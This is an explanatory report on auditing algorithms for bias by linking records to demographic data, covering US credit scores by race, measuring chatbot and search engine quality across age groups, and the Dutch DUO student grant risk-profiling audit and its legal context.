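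Among people with the same credit score, repayment differs by parents' income as well as by race. At a score of 650, 54% of people whose parents were in the poorest fifth fell seriously behind, compared with 43% of those whose parents were in the richest fifth.

Among people with the same credit score, the racial difference in missed payments was largest in their early to mid-twenties. Bakker and colleagues explain that missed payments diverge before scores do because a new credit file contains little history. By about 30, the score reflects more history and the difference is smaller, but it then stays about the same for the rest of people's lives.

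When the researchers made their own predictions from the credit files, they got similar results, which suggests that the errors come from the information in the files and not from VantageScore's formula. The Federal Reserve had also found errors in the same direction with other scores in another decade, so the result is among the better established in this field.

### Why a study using postcodes found no bias

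In 2022, VantageScore Solutions, which produces the score, reached the opposite conclusion. It had no data on individuals' race, so it used the racial mix of each person's postcode, and found that people with the same score fell behind on payments at nearly the same rate whatever their race. Bakker and colleagues repeated this analysis on their own data, got the same result, and concluded that it came mainly from using postcodes.

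As in the test on party registration, weighting by probable race misses differences between neighbours. For example, two postcodes might each have 1,000 people who score 650, with one group 70% Black, the other 10% Black, and everyone else white. If 61% of the Black residents and 47% of the white residents fall behind in both places, the weighted rates are 55.8% for Black residents and 50.5% for white residents, so the measured gap is about 5 points instead of 14.

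In the Federal Reserve's data, the gap in average scores also shrank when race was estimated from neighbourhood instead of taken from individual records. The gap between white and Black people was 28.4 ranks using race from social security files, but 15.1 using the racial mix of each person's census block. After adjustments for age, income and neighbourhood, it was 13.4 ranks with recorded race but only 2.5 with the neighbourhood estimate, so an auditor without individual records might have concluded that those factors explained almost all of the gap.

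Using postcodes in place of each person's race doesn't always shrink the measured gap between groups. In Bakker and colleagues' data, the median score in postcodes where more than 60% of residents are Black was 602, almost the same as the 604 for all Black people. Non-Black residents probably raise the figure for those postcodes, while Black people living there may have lower scores than Black people elsewhere, so the two errors would cancel. Postcodes can therefore give a nearly correct estimate of a group's average score even when they give the wrong answer about accuracy.

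An earlier industry study had the same limitation. Fair Isaac, which makes the competing FICO score, used about 800,000 credit records to compare postcodes with large minority populations to the rest of the country. According to the Federal Reserve, the company concluded that its scores were effective and fair for both populations.

### Understating a group's risk while penalising those who repay

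A credit score can both understate Black borrowers' risk and treat reliable Black borrowers badly, as an invented example with only two possible scores shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring 700 | 800 | 400 |
| Of whom default | 80 (10%) | 60 (15%) |
| People scoring 600 | 200 | 600 |
| Of whom default | 80 (40%) | 300 (50%) |
| People who repay | 840 | 640 |
| Average score of people who repay | 686 | 653 |

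At either score, members of group B default more often than members of group A, so by this standard the score is too high for group B. A lender who trusts the score will lose more money on group B than expected.

But the 640 people in group B who repay score 33 points lower on average than the 840 people in group A who repay. If the lender refuses everyone who scores 600, it turns away 300 of those 640 people in group B (47%) and 120 of those 840 in group A (14%). By this standard, the score is too low for group B.

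Adjusting scores to mean the same in both groups would put reliable borrowers in group B at a greater disadvantage. Suppose that in group A, the default rate falls by 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in score. Group B's scores of 700 and 600 would then have to drop to 683 and 567 to indicate the same default rates as in group A. Reliable borrowers in group B would average 629, and their disadvantage would grow from 33 points to 57.

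The real data follow the same pattern. Among people born between 1978 and 1985 who did not fall seriously behind on payments between 2016 and 2020, white people had an average score of 735 in 2016. Black people's scores were 75 points lower on average, and Hispanic people's were 36 points lower. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if the score used race to improve accuracy, the average gap between Black and white people would rise from about 100 points to about 130.

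The two standards test different claims. Comparing people with equal scores suggests that scores understate, rather than exaggerate, the risk of lending to Black people as a group. Comparing people who repaid supports the claim that a Black person who pays every bill can expect a worse score than a white person who does the same. Neither comparison shows whether lenders discriminate, because a loan officer could turn away Black applicants with good scores and an audit of the score would not detect it.

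As with COMPAS, no adjustment to an imperfect score can satisfy both standards while one group defaults more often. But better information about individuals could reduce the harm. If 600 people all get the same score because their credit files contain very little, a lender can't pick out the 300 who would repay.

Blattner and Nelson studied this problem in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), using credit records for 50 million people linked to property deeds and other data. In their model of the US mortgage market, making scores equally precise for every group would roughly halve the gaps in loan approval. The simulation doesn't show where the missing information would come from. More information also wouldn't necessarily bring average scores closer together. Bakker and colleagues cite a study of mortgage applications in which adding account details would have widened the gap between Black and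 white applicants.

### Is a late payment a fair measure of the truth?

One problem with using the payment record as quasi-ground truth is that much of it has nothing to do with loans. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had been at least 90 days late on a payment in the previous four years. The most common cause was a debt sent to a collection agency, usually an unpaid phone, television, electricity or gas bill. Medical bills came next.

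A missed phone bill is weak evidence that someone will miss a mortgage payment, since people short of money may pay the mortgage first. Many of these accounts also appear in credit files mainly when something has gone wrong, so paying the electricity company on time for ten years may not improve a customer's credit score. Student loans and utility, medical and similar accounts made up only about 10% of the new accounts in the Federal Reserve's data but more than half of the bad ones.

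These bills don't explain why scores understate Black borrowers' risk, though. With those accounts removed, Black borrowers still defaulted more often than their scores predicted. Removing medical, utility and similar collections from the broader measure reduced the excess for Black borrowers by only about 0.1 points.

A credit score may also help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose everyone in groups A and B has a 10% chance of defaulting on a cheap loan and a 20% chance on an expensive one. A score wrongly rates group B as riskier, so lenders charge its members more. Group B then defaults at 20% and group A at 10%, as the score predicted. An audit would find the score accurate, even though the two groups would have defaulted at the same rate on equal terms.

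The evidence suggests that loan terms are not the main cause of the racial difference. They explained almost none of it in the Federal Reserve's study. Many young people also first fall behind on phone and electricity bills, and those companies tend to offer everyone standard terms. But this evidence doesn't cover the effect of being refused a loan. Someone who can't borrow $500 for a car repair may pay for the repair and miss the electricity bill. Groups with low scores do report more difficulty covering unexpected expenses and rely more on payday loans and pawn shops. Bakker and colleagues leave the effect of the score itself on repayment to future research.

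Income and wealth together account for at most 10% to 35% of the differences in late payment between groups, so the payment record is not simply a measure of how much money people have. Where people grew up seems to matter more. By comparing children who moved at different ages, the researchers estimate that time spent in a place during childhood explains at least half of the differences between home towns. A record of late payment can therefore be accurate and still partly reflect circumstances the person never chose. Linked data cannot settle whether a lender may hold the late payment against them.

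The record is also incomplete, because only people who get a loan can repay it or default on it. The Federal Reserve expects that the people whom lenders refused would have done worse on average. If lenders use other information to screen out the riskiest Black applicants at a given score, the default rate among those they accept will be lower than it would be for all Black applicants with that score.

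Mortgage lenders look at more than a credit score, and their extra checks may remove the racial difference in default that exists at the same score in the wider population. This may explain why Blattner and Nelson, unlike Bakker and colleagues, found no such difference among mortgage applicants. An error in the score therefore doesn't necessarily affect the decisions of every lender who uses it.

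### People with no score

An accuracy audit can't include people without a prediction to check. About one in six people in the Federal Reserve's sample had neither of the commercial scores, mostly because they had too few active accounts. People without scores were more likely to be Black, young or living in a poorer area, so the results leave out a larger share of the groups the study was meant to protect.

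Newer credit scores cover more people. VantageScore says a conventional model needs at least one account that has been open for six months and at least one that a lender has reported on in the past six months. VantageScore 4.0 drops these requirements. In Bakker and colleagues' data, 91% of all people and 94% of Black people had a credit file by age 30. At least among people whom the Census Bureau can link, having a file is no longer the biggest difference between the groups.

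Estimates of how many adults lack a file or a score vary widely. A report by Experian, another of the three bureaus, gives two.

| Source of estimate | Adults with no file | Adults with a file but no score |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, based on the 2010 census | 26 million (11%) | 19 million (8%) |
| VantageScore, based on 2019 census data | 11 million (4%) | 37 million (15%) |

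Part of the difference may come from fragments, which are partial files on people who also have a main file. An analyst who counts each fragment as a person will find fewer people with no file and more with a file but no score.

Subtracting the number of files from the number of adults also undercounts the adults who have no file. Suppose a country has 100 adults, 90 of whom have a file, and the bureau holds 6 more files for people who have moved abroad. Subtracting 96 files from 100 adults gives 4 adults without a file, but the true number is 10. Linking individuals avoids this mistake, which is probably why Bakker and colleagues found more people without files than some recent estimates based on totals.

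Having no credit score can hurt an applicant as much as having a bad one. Critical Race Digital Studies' *Alternative Data and the Future of Credit Scoring* quotes a research group's finding that lenders assume applicants without a score are high risk and almost always refuse them. A lender that refuses everyone without a score never learns which of them would have repaid. The Federal Reserve suggested adding rent and other regular bills to credit files, which could give some of these applicants a score. This would help people who pay those bills on time but could hurt those who don't. Unpaid household bills are already the most common reason for young people's late payments.

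## Can the method measure the quality of a search engine or a chatbot?

Linked government records can show who uses a search engine or chatbot, but rarely how well it serves them. An auditor can check a credit score against later payments, but no public body records whether a chatbot's answer about a rash or a pension was right. The auditor therefore has to measure quality from users' behaviour in the log or by having people grade the answers.

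### Signals in the log

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but few users do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks and found ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Companies therefore also look at what users do after getting an answer. In 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 dislikes, 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones.

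These signals are ambiguous. *TRACE* (2026), a method for diagnosing the failures of AI agents, gives an abruptly ended session as much weight as a thumbs-down, but some users leave because the first answer was all they needed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers two causes of negative feedback other than a poor answer: a badly written request and a refusal to help.

An ambiguous signal is most misleading when it means different things in different groups. For example, younger users might be quicker to try again than older users, even if a chatbot answers both equally well.

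| | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 20% | 20% |
| Rephrase after a bad answer | 60% | 30% |
| Rephrase after a good answer | 10% | 5% |
| All requests rephrased | 20% | 10% |

An auditor who treated rephrasing as failure would report that the chatbot fails younger users twice as often.

Time spent on a page has the same problem. Search engines often count a click as successful if the user stays on the page for more than 30 seconds. If an older user takes 35 seconds to see that a page is useless and a younger one takes 20, only the older user's wasted click counts as a success.

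Software can also look for signs of satisfaction in what the user writes next. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and academic economists, used a language model to sort users' replies into good, bad and unknown. By July 2025, good replies were more than four times as common as bad ones. But human raters barely agreed with each other on such judgements, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post on the study's methods.

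This approach also requires the user to reply to the AI's answer. In the coding assistant study, about a third of conversations had only one message from the user. If older users tend to write "thank you" and younger users leave without replying, the software will record more satisfaction among older users for the same answers.

### The audit of Bing

Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, tried to separate differences in user behaviour from differences in search quality. They examined two weeks of searches on Microsoft's Bing from February 2016, covering 32 million views of results pages by 4 million American users on desktop and laptop computers.

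The researchers used the age and sex that users entered when they registered. To catch false entries, they predicted both from each person's searches and dropped anyone whose prediction didn't match. This probably also removed honest users whose searches were unusual for their age, and Bing may have served those users differently. Linked government records could have confirmed birth years without excluding them.

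The audit used four measures:

- the number of clicks on a results page
- the number of clicks that led to more than 30 seconds on a page
- how often users rephrased a search
- "graded utility", an estimate of satisfaction based on the outcome of the search and the effort it took

Men and women had similar results. Older users did better than younger ones on all four measures, but they also searched for different things. They made more navigational searches (30%, compared with 13% for younger users), which look for a particular website and are less ambiguous.

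Mehrotra and colleagues used three methods to allow for such differences. One of them, context matching, compared only navigational searches with the same wording, the same first eight results and the same final page, where the user had stayed for more than 30 seconds. This left 1.2 million views, under 4% of the total, and most of the age difference disappeared.

That result is weaker evidence of equal quality than it seems, because every search in the comparison appeared to succeed. If Bing had failed younger users more often, the matching would have discarded many of those failures. The matching would also have hidden any harm from showing different age groups different results.

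Their multilevel model covered a wider range of searches, using a sample of 1.4 million views. For graded utility, it has the form

expected value = α + β × difficulty of the search,

with a separate α and β for each combination of age, sex and topic. Older users still did slightly better, and their lead in successful clicks was larger on difficult searches. But the model could not account for what people meant by a search, so two people who typed the same words might have wanted different things.

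The last method compared pairs of users from different groups who had made the same search. Which user counted as more satisfied depended first on whether either had rephrased the search, and then on large differences in graded utility or successful clicks. The probability that the older user was more satisfied was only slightly above 50%. But any difference in rephrasing counted, however small, so a group that rephrased out of habit would have looked less satisfied.

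Mehrotra and colleagues applied a simpler version of the method to a competing search engine, using clicks recorded by the analytics company comScore in 2011. Older users again scored slightly higher. Because two independently developed search engines showed the same pattern, the researchers suspect that it reflects differences between the age groups rather than in how well the engines serve them. That is plausible, but both engines could also have served younger people slightly worse.

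### Equal answers, unequal averages

Adjusting for what people ask can remove a misleading gap in quality between groups, but it can also remove a real one. Suppose a chatbot edits letters well but answers pension questions poorly, no matter who asks.

| Request | Good answers, either group | Share of younger users' requests | Share of older users' requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a letter | 90% | 90% | 50% |
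| Answer a pension question | 50% | 10% | 50% |

Overall, younger users get good answers 86% of the time and older users 70%, although the chatbot treats them equally on both tasks. An auditor can split any such gap exactly. For each task, let w be its share of a group's requests and q the share of good answers. Write Y for younger users, O for older users and a bar for the average of the two groups. Then

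gap = Σ w̄(q_Y − q_O) + Σ q̄(w_Y − w_O).

The first sum is the part due to different quality on the same task, and it is zero here. The second is the part due to different requests, and it accounts for all 16 points.

Something similar could happen with ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found more than seven good replies for every bad one when users were chatting or expressing themselves, but only 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. Users with typically male names made relatively more requests for technical help and media. Their average satisfaction could therefore be lower even if ChatGPT answered each request equally well for everyone.

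Whether to adjust for task depends on what the auditor wants to know. The adjusted gap of zero is correct if the auditor is asking whether the chatbot gives an older person a worse answer to the same request. But if the auditor wants to know whether it serves older people as well as younger ones, the 16-point gap is the right measure, because adjusting would hide the need to improve the chatbot's pension answers.

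Adjustment can also mislead when the system's failures affect the variable used to adjust. If only older people ask a certain pension question and the system answers it badly, an auditor who measures difficulty by how often users seem satisfied will mistake the system's failure for a hard question. Bad answers can also change what people ask. If older users give up on pension questions and ask only for help with letters, even the unadjusted gap will shrink.

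Adjusting for writing style raises a similar problem, because if a model penalises the way a group tends to write, the adjustment removes part of the bias the auditor is looking for. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) examined how language models from three providers ranked people's writing. Adjusting for topic, length, sentiment and related features removed several differences by education and income, but the models still favoured authors aged 65 and over and under-represented those aged 25 to 34.

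If task categories are too broad, a quality gap between age groups may still reflect different questions. "Retirement planning", for example, could mean starting a pension at 25 or drawing on one at 65.

### What OpenAI joined and what it left out

Chatterji and colleagues linked ChatGPT accounts to publicly available information about the jobs and education of about 130,000 users, but not to government records of age or race. A vendor gathered the information. OpenAI's researchers never saw an individual's job or education record and could analyse the data only in a data clean room, a protected system that ran approved calculations and returned results for groups of at least 100 people.

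The researchers took age from users who had stated it, guessed gender from first names, and had no data on race. They used the joined data to examine how ChatGPT use varies by job and education, and found that educated users and those in highly paid professions were more likely to use it for work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a page of usage figures updated in October, also breaks down topics by stated age and by gender guessed from names, but doesn't report race or the quality of answers.

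An earlier OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), tested quality without finding out who the users were. It took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. The names were typical of men or women and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. GPT-4o then graded another OpenAI model's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The study found no statistically significant difference in quality by gender or race.

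Because the requests were identical, the comparison adjusts for task as strictly as possible and isolates the effect of the name. ChatGPT had the name in only about 15% of a user's chats at the time. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect gaps caused by what people ask or how they write. They also left out age and tested only English.

The grading model's ratings of whether pairs of answers reflected harmful stereotypes had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.86 for gender, but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names. These figures concern stereotypes, so they don't show how well the model graded accuracy.

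Later experiments suggest that a name is a poor substitute for a real user. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that two models' answers were particularly sensitive to signs of a user's age, religion and region. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), one set of questions showed a significant difference between users aged 18 to 34 and those over 55 when the prompt stated the user's age. The difference was significant but reversed when the clue was a human-written chat history, and it was not significant when the only clue was a name.

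### When a public record does hold an outcome

Education is a partial exception, because schools record what students have learned. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly chose which grades would use it with Khan Academy's practice software, and compared students' scores on the district's mathematics tests. They also matched students' messages to the tutor with logs of their exercises.

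Scores rose by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, about as much as other research predicts for students using the practice software without the tutor. The typical student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. The test scores therefore show that the programme as a whole worked, but they are a poor measure of the quality of the tutor's answers.

An auditor can compare such effects between groups. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues (2026) found that chatbot messages raised college students' final grades, with generally similar effects across demographic groups. The exception was a microeconomics course, where women who got the messages earned grades seven percentage points higher than women who didn't. Equal effects on grades don't prove that the chatbot answers both groups equally well, because one group might have more help from teachers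 or family when the chatbot is wrong.

### What a linked audit of a chatbot would need

As of early December 2026, no published audit appears to have linked an AI assistant's logs to government records of age or race and compared the quality of its answers across those groups. The parts of such an audit exist separately.

If the law allows it, a company could match its accounts to a voter roll that records race. *Longitudinal Relational Publics and their Discursive Overlap with Issue Publics* (2026) did this with Twitter accounts, using names and locations, but the match left out non-voters and anyone whose profile differed from their voter record.

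Another option is to recruit people from the voter roll and ask them to share their conversations. Researchers then know each person's age from the start and don't have to guess which record is theirs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) recruited participants this way for an experiment on persuasion. The researchers had email addresses for 13.1 million voters in three states, but only 2,566 people finished the study. People aged 65 and over made up 29% of registered voters but 22% of those who finished. Of the three states' voter files, only Florida's recorded race.

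Either sample would describe only the people who use the chatbot. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 61% of American adults under 30 said they used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those 65 and over. Older people who stopped using the chatbot because of poor answers would be largely missing from recent logs.

The auditor would then draw a random sample of conversations from each group, including abandoned ones and those with a single message. Independent graders who don't know the user's age or race would check the answers against reliable sources. Experts would need to grade answers on subjects such as medicine, and at least two people should grade some of the same answers to measure how often they agree. For stories or personal advice, which have no single right answer, the graders should come from a range of groups.

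If about 80% of answers are good, an auditor would need only about 1,000 conversations per group, each from a different user, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Testing for a gap that size within each of five tasks would take about 5,000 conversations per group. The auditor should report both the overall gap and the gap between groups doing the same tasks.

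The graded sample could also make the signals in the log more useful. Let r be the share of requests that a group rephrases, s the share it rephrases after a bad answer and f the share after a good one. Then

share of bad answers = (r − f) / (s − f).

In the earlier example, this gives (20 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 20% for younger users and (10 − 5) / (30 − 5) = 20% for older users. The auditor could then estimate quality across many ungraded conversations, provided s and f are the same there as in the graded sample. The auditor would need to measure s and f again for different tasks, or if the company added a retry button.

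## Who may join the records, and what is lost when only totals come back?

Often only a public body, such as a statistics office, may join a usage log to records of people's age or origin. If it returns totals instead of a row for each person, an auditor can show that a gap exists and roughly where it arose. But the auditor usually can't adjust for other factors or compare groups that nobody requested in advance.

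### How the Dutch student grant audit worked

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO) used a simple formula to pick out students who might only be pretending to have left home. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, give it as

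risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + age adjustment).

The education factor ran from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for students at the lowest levels of vocational training. Younger students and those who lived near their parents got more points. Without the adjustment, an 18-year-old in basic vocational training who lived 500 metres from home scored 1.2 × 100 = 120. A 22-year-old university student who lived 100 kilometres away scored 0.8 × 15 = 12. DUO treated 60 or more as high risk. Its staff then worked down the list and chose whom to check, usually with a home visit.

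DUO didn't record where students or their parents came from. In June 2023, journalists reported that more than 95% of the students appealing against its decisions had a migration background. DUO asked the consultancy PwC and the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit to investigate. PwC used postcode-level migration statistics but couldn't establish with certainty whether DUO had treated similar students alike, according to Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024).

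DUO then sent its data to Statistics Netherlands, which holds the country's population statistics. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* lists what DUO supplied, including each student's citizen service number, education, age, distance from parents, risk category and the result of any check. Statistics Netherlands could use the citizen service number to look up each student's origin. In May 2024 it returned only totals, for 1,401 groups drawn from more than 300,000 students in five separate years.

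A student counted as being of non-European origin if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. This isn't the same as race, so a Black student whose grandparents came from Suriname but whose parents were born in the Netherlands counted as Dutch. If DUO's process also disadvantaged such students, the totals understate the racial gap.

### Rates at each stage

The best year to examine is 2014, the last year when new students at every level could get the grant. The rates below are calculated from the numbers and percentages that Algorithm Audit published. "Everyone else" means students of Dutch or other European origin.

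| Stage, 2014 | Students | Rate, non-European origin | Rate, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | | |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 28.2% | 14.1% |
| Visited at home | 2,810 | 3.25% | 0.53% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 1.31% | 0.44% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 1.96% | 0.09% |

Students of non-European origin were 2.0 times as likely as students of solely Dutch origin to get a high score, 6.2 times as likely to get a visit and 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing.

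The formula produced a gap without using origin because two of its inputs were related to origin. Students of non-European origin made up 63% of grant recipients at the lowest vocational levels but 13% at universities, and they more often lived close to their parents. Age worked slightly in their favour because they were older on average and the formula gave older students fewer points.

DUO staff's choices added more to the gap than the formula did. Algorithm Audit's figures by risk category cover 3,180 students picked for a check, 370 more than were visited, probably because some visits never took place.

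| Risk category, 2014 | Picked, non-European origin | Picked, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Medium to very low | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| All students | 3.7% | 0.6% |

The earlier formula for separating a chatbot's quality from its users' requests can also split this 3.1-point gap. About 0.9 points come from the risk categories and 2.2 from differences in who was picked within the same category. The 2.2 may be a little too high, because staff worked through the list in order of score, and the high-risk category includes both a student with a score of 60 and one with 120.

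Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it points out that the staff's instructions could have had the same effect. For example, the instructions excluded student houses from visits and required staff to consider whether a student was registered with relatives.

According to the same totals, DUO found misuse in 60% of its visits to students of non-European origin and in 16% of its visits to everyone else. This seems to favour DUO, because if staff had visited the first group on weaker grounds, one would expect them to find misuse less often in that group. But the figures don't show that those students misused the grant more often, because DUO didn't choose whom to visit at random. The random samples of students it drew in 2014 and 2017 were too small to compare by origin.

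DUO's findings are also only an approximate ground truth. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that DUO could take away a student's grant based on a few conversations with neighbours, and that it lost one in four of the court cases students brought. If inspectors accepted weaker evidence against some students than against others, the 60% would be inflated. The totals can't show whether this happened, because they count verdicts without recording the evidence behind them.

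### What the totals changed

The government had apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, two months before the totals arrived. The totals provided a measurement of the bias, which the education minister told parliament seemed "even more pronounced than we thought". They were also broadly consistent with the journalists' finding, though the figure was lower. Students of non-European origin made up between 79% and 85% of those who lodged an objection in the four years examined. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, so the gap arose before that stage.

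In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that DUO couldn't use evidence it had obtained through a discriminatory selection process. The following month, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had broken EU data protection law because it had no objective justification for its risk factors, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, a legal news summary. The government also set aside €61 million to refund about 10,000 current and former students. Delta's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* puts the refunds at €47 million and the cost of administering them at €14 million. Under a later scheme, each affected student can receive up to €2,000 more, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation of up to 2,000 euros*.

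Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) welcomed the refunds but argued that nobody in government had fully tested the system against discrimination law. Such a test involves judging whether a difference in treatment is sufficiently justified, which can't be determined from a table of rates. Amnesty also argued that the formula discriminated by social class, since it automatically scored vocational students higher. That scoring could be seen without linked records because education was an input to the formula.

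### What can't be worked out from totals

Statistics Netherlands returned the number of students of each origin for every combination of education, age and distance from home. Separately, it returned the number of each origin for every combination of risk category and selection. Because it didn't return origin, education and selection together, an auditor can't check whether staff picked students of different origins equally often among those with the same education, age and distance from home.

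Two tables of totals can leave a lot unknown, as an invented example shows. Groups A and B have 1,000 students each. One table shows that staff picked 80 students from A and 70 from B. The other shows that 100 of the students they picked live near their parents and 50 live far away. Both rows below fit these totals.

| | A, near (600) | B, near (400) | A, far (400) | B, far (600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
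| Only distance matters | 60 (10%) | 40 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 30 (5%) |
| Group matters too | 75 (12.5%) | 25 (6.3%) | 5 (1.3%) | 45 (7.5%) |

In the top row, staff treat the two groups identically. In the bottom row, they pick students from A twice as often as students from B among those who live near their parents, but much less often among those who live far away. Telling these two cases apart requires a single table that combines group, distance and selection.

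Researchers also can't regroup totals afterwards. By 2019, new university students no longer qualified for the grant, so Algorithm Audit wanted to look only at vocational students. It could do this when describing students' origins, but the figures on risk and selection didn't separate vocational students from university students who had kept an older entitlement, so those results had to cover both groups.

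Statistics Netherlands rounded each count to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. The rounding hardly affects the main findings, since an error of five is trivial among 2,400 high-risk students picked for a check, but it matters a great deal in small groups. In 2019, staff picked about 40 students whose risk was unknown, and about 30 of them were of non-European origin. The published share is 75%, but the true share could be anywhere from 57% (25 of 44) to 97% (34 of 35), so the published figure is almost useless for judging how staff treated that group.

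Totals are rounded because exact ones can reveal information about individuals. Suppose one table shows 24 students of non-European origin in a group, and a second table that leaves out one student shows 23. Anyone who knows which student is missing learns that she is of non-European origin. After rounding, both tables show 20.

Most of these losses come from what the office released, not from the linkage. A statistician inside the office could have compared selection rates by origin, holding education, age and distance constant, and released only the adjusted gap. That single number, based on thousands of people, would have been more useful than the figures for many of the 1,401 groups.

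### Searching for disadvantaged groups without origin data

Few organisations can get even totals. Holstege and colleagues tested what an auditor could find without them, using a clustering tool that looks for groups of people whom a system treats differently. They gave the tool each student's education, age and distance from home, and whether the formula had scored the student as high risk, but not the student's origin.

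The tool starts with all students in one cluster. At each step it splits the cluster in which the outcome varies most into two, grouping students with similar characteristics. It keeps the split if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than the original's. Because a search like this will find some difference by chance, the researchers found the clusters using 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%.

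The analysis produced three clusters for 2014. The researchers used the totals from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each cluster were of non-European origin.

| Cluster | Students | Scored as high risk | Non-European origin (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at university, mostly far from home | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
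| Mostly vocational, closer to home | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk students also had the largest share of students of non-European origin, so the tool pointed towards the right group. But this was an easy test, because the tool sorted students by the same three characteristics that the formula used, and anyone could have seen from the formula that it penalised vocational students who lived near home. The tool should be more useful for a complicated model that is hard to interpret.

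The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier run by Algorithm Audit, the cluster with the highest risk scores contained only students at the upper vocational levels and none from the lowest levels, where most students were of non-European origin. An auditor who had only that result might have investigated the wrong group of students.

Leaving people out can reverse the result. The researchers excluded students whose distance from home was unknown, because the formula gave them no real score. Many of these students were born outside Europe and had parents whose address DUO didn't know. In the 2019 totals, students of non-European origin were slightly less likely than other students to be high risk when everyone was included, but about 1.4 times as likely when the unknown category was dropped.

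The tool covered only the risk scores, but most of the gap in checks arose when staff chose from the list. The researchers describe the tool as a starting point for human experts, not a way to establish discrimination.

### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and some other subjects. Age and sex are not on that list, so a European company can usually use its own records to compare its system's quality across age groups, but not across ethnic groups.

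The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems use such sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The provider may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else and must delete it once the bias is corrected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception beyond high-risk systems, so an auditor needs to check which version applies. Holstege and colleagues warn that it is still uncertain how the exception fits with the GDPR.

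The exception might not have helped DUO anyway. Amnesty International points out that a formula as simple as DUO's may not count as an AI system under the Act. DUO needed no such exception under the Dutch arrangement, because it never received any student's origin. A company could arguably do the same if a statistics office agreed to help, and this may be the safest legal route to linkage in Europe.

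American law restricts collecting data on race more than analyzing it. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, as Xin and colleagues explain. Mortgages are the exception, because another law requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race. A mortgage audit can use that data without linking records, while an audit of car loans or credit cards has to get race from linked records or infer it. Both the Federal Reserve and Bakker and colleagues could study credit scores by race because public bodies linked the records, so no lender had to ask applicants about race.

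Limits on the use of voter files differ by state. Georgia, one of the six southern states that record race, forbids commercial use of its list. California allows use for purposes such as elections, scholarship, journalism and government. A university researcher auditing an app would probably qualify in both states, but a company testing its own product might not, even if it wants to find out whether the product treats Black customers worse.

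Insurance regulators have gone furthest in accepting inferred race. Xin and colleagues describe draft testing rules in Colorado and a circular letter in New York that let insurers determine customers' race from data they have or infer it with accepted statistical methods. This doesn't rule out linking records, but it gives insurers little reason to try it, since inference is cheaper.

That is a weakness because inferred race can distort a gap substantially. Suppose a regulator required further investigation whenever approval rates differed by 5 points or more. If labelling errors reduce every gap to 80% of its true size, an insurer with a real gap of 6 points would measure 4.8 and avoid investigation. If errors inflate gaps, an insurer with a real gap of 4 points could be investigated. Requiring a linked sample of customers whose stated race is known, even in one state, would at least show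 whether to expect measured gaps to be too small or too large.

### Protecting people who never gave their race

Someone who signs up for an app and never mentions her race may not expect the company to find it in a voter roll. The company could then use her race to choose which ads she sees or what price she pays, and anyone who steals the file would learn it too. A false match leaves the company with a wrong entry that she doesn't know about and can't correct.

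If a third party joins the records, the company doesn't see the sensitive label. How much the third party learns depends on the design. In the Federal Reserve's credit study, the Social Security Administration never saw the credit records. Statistics Netherlands, however, received students' identity numbers together with their risk categories and the results of their checks, so for a time it could see both a student's origin and whether DUO suspected that student of fraud. The first design exposes less, but someone still has to analyse the joined records, as the Federal Reserve did.

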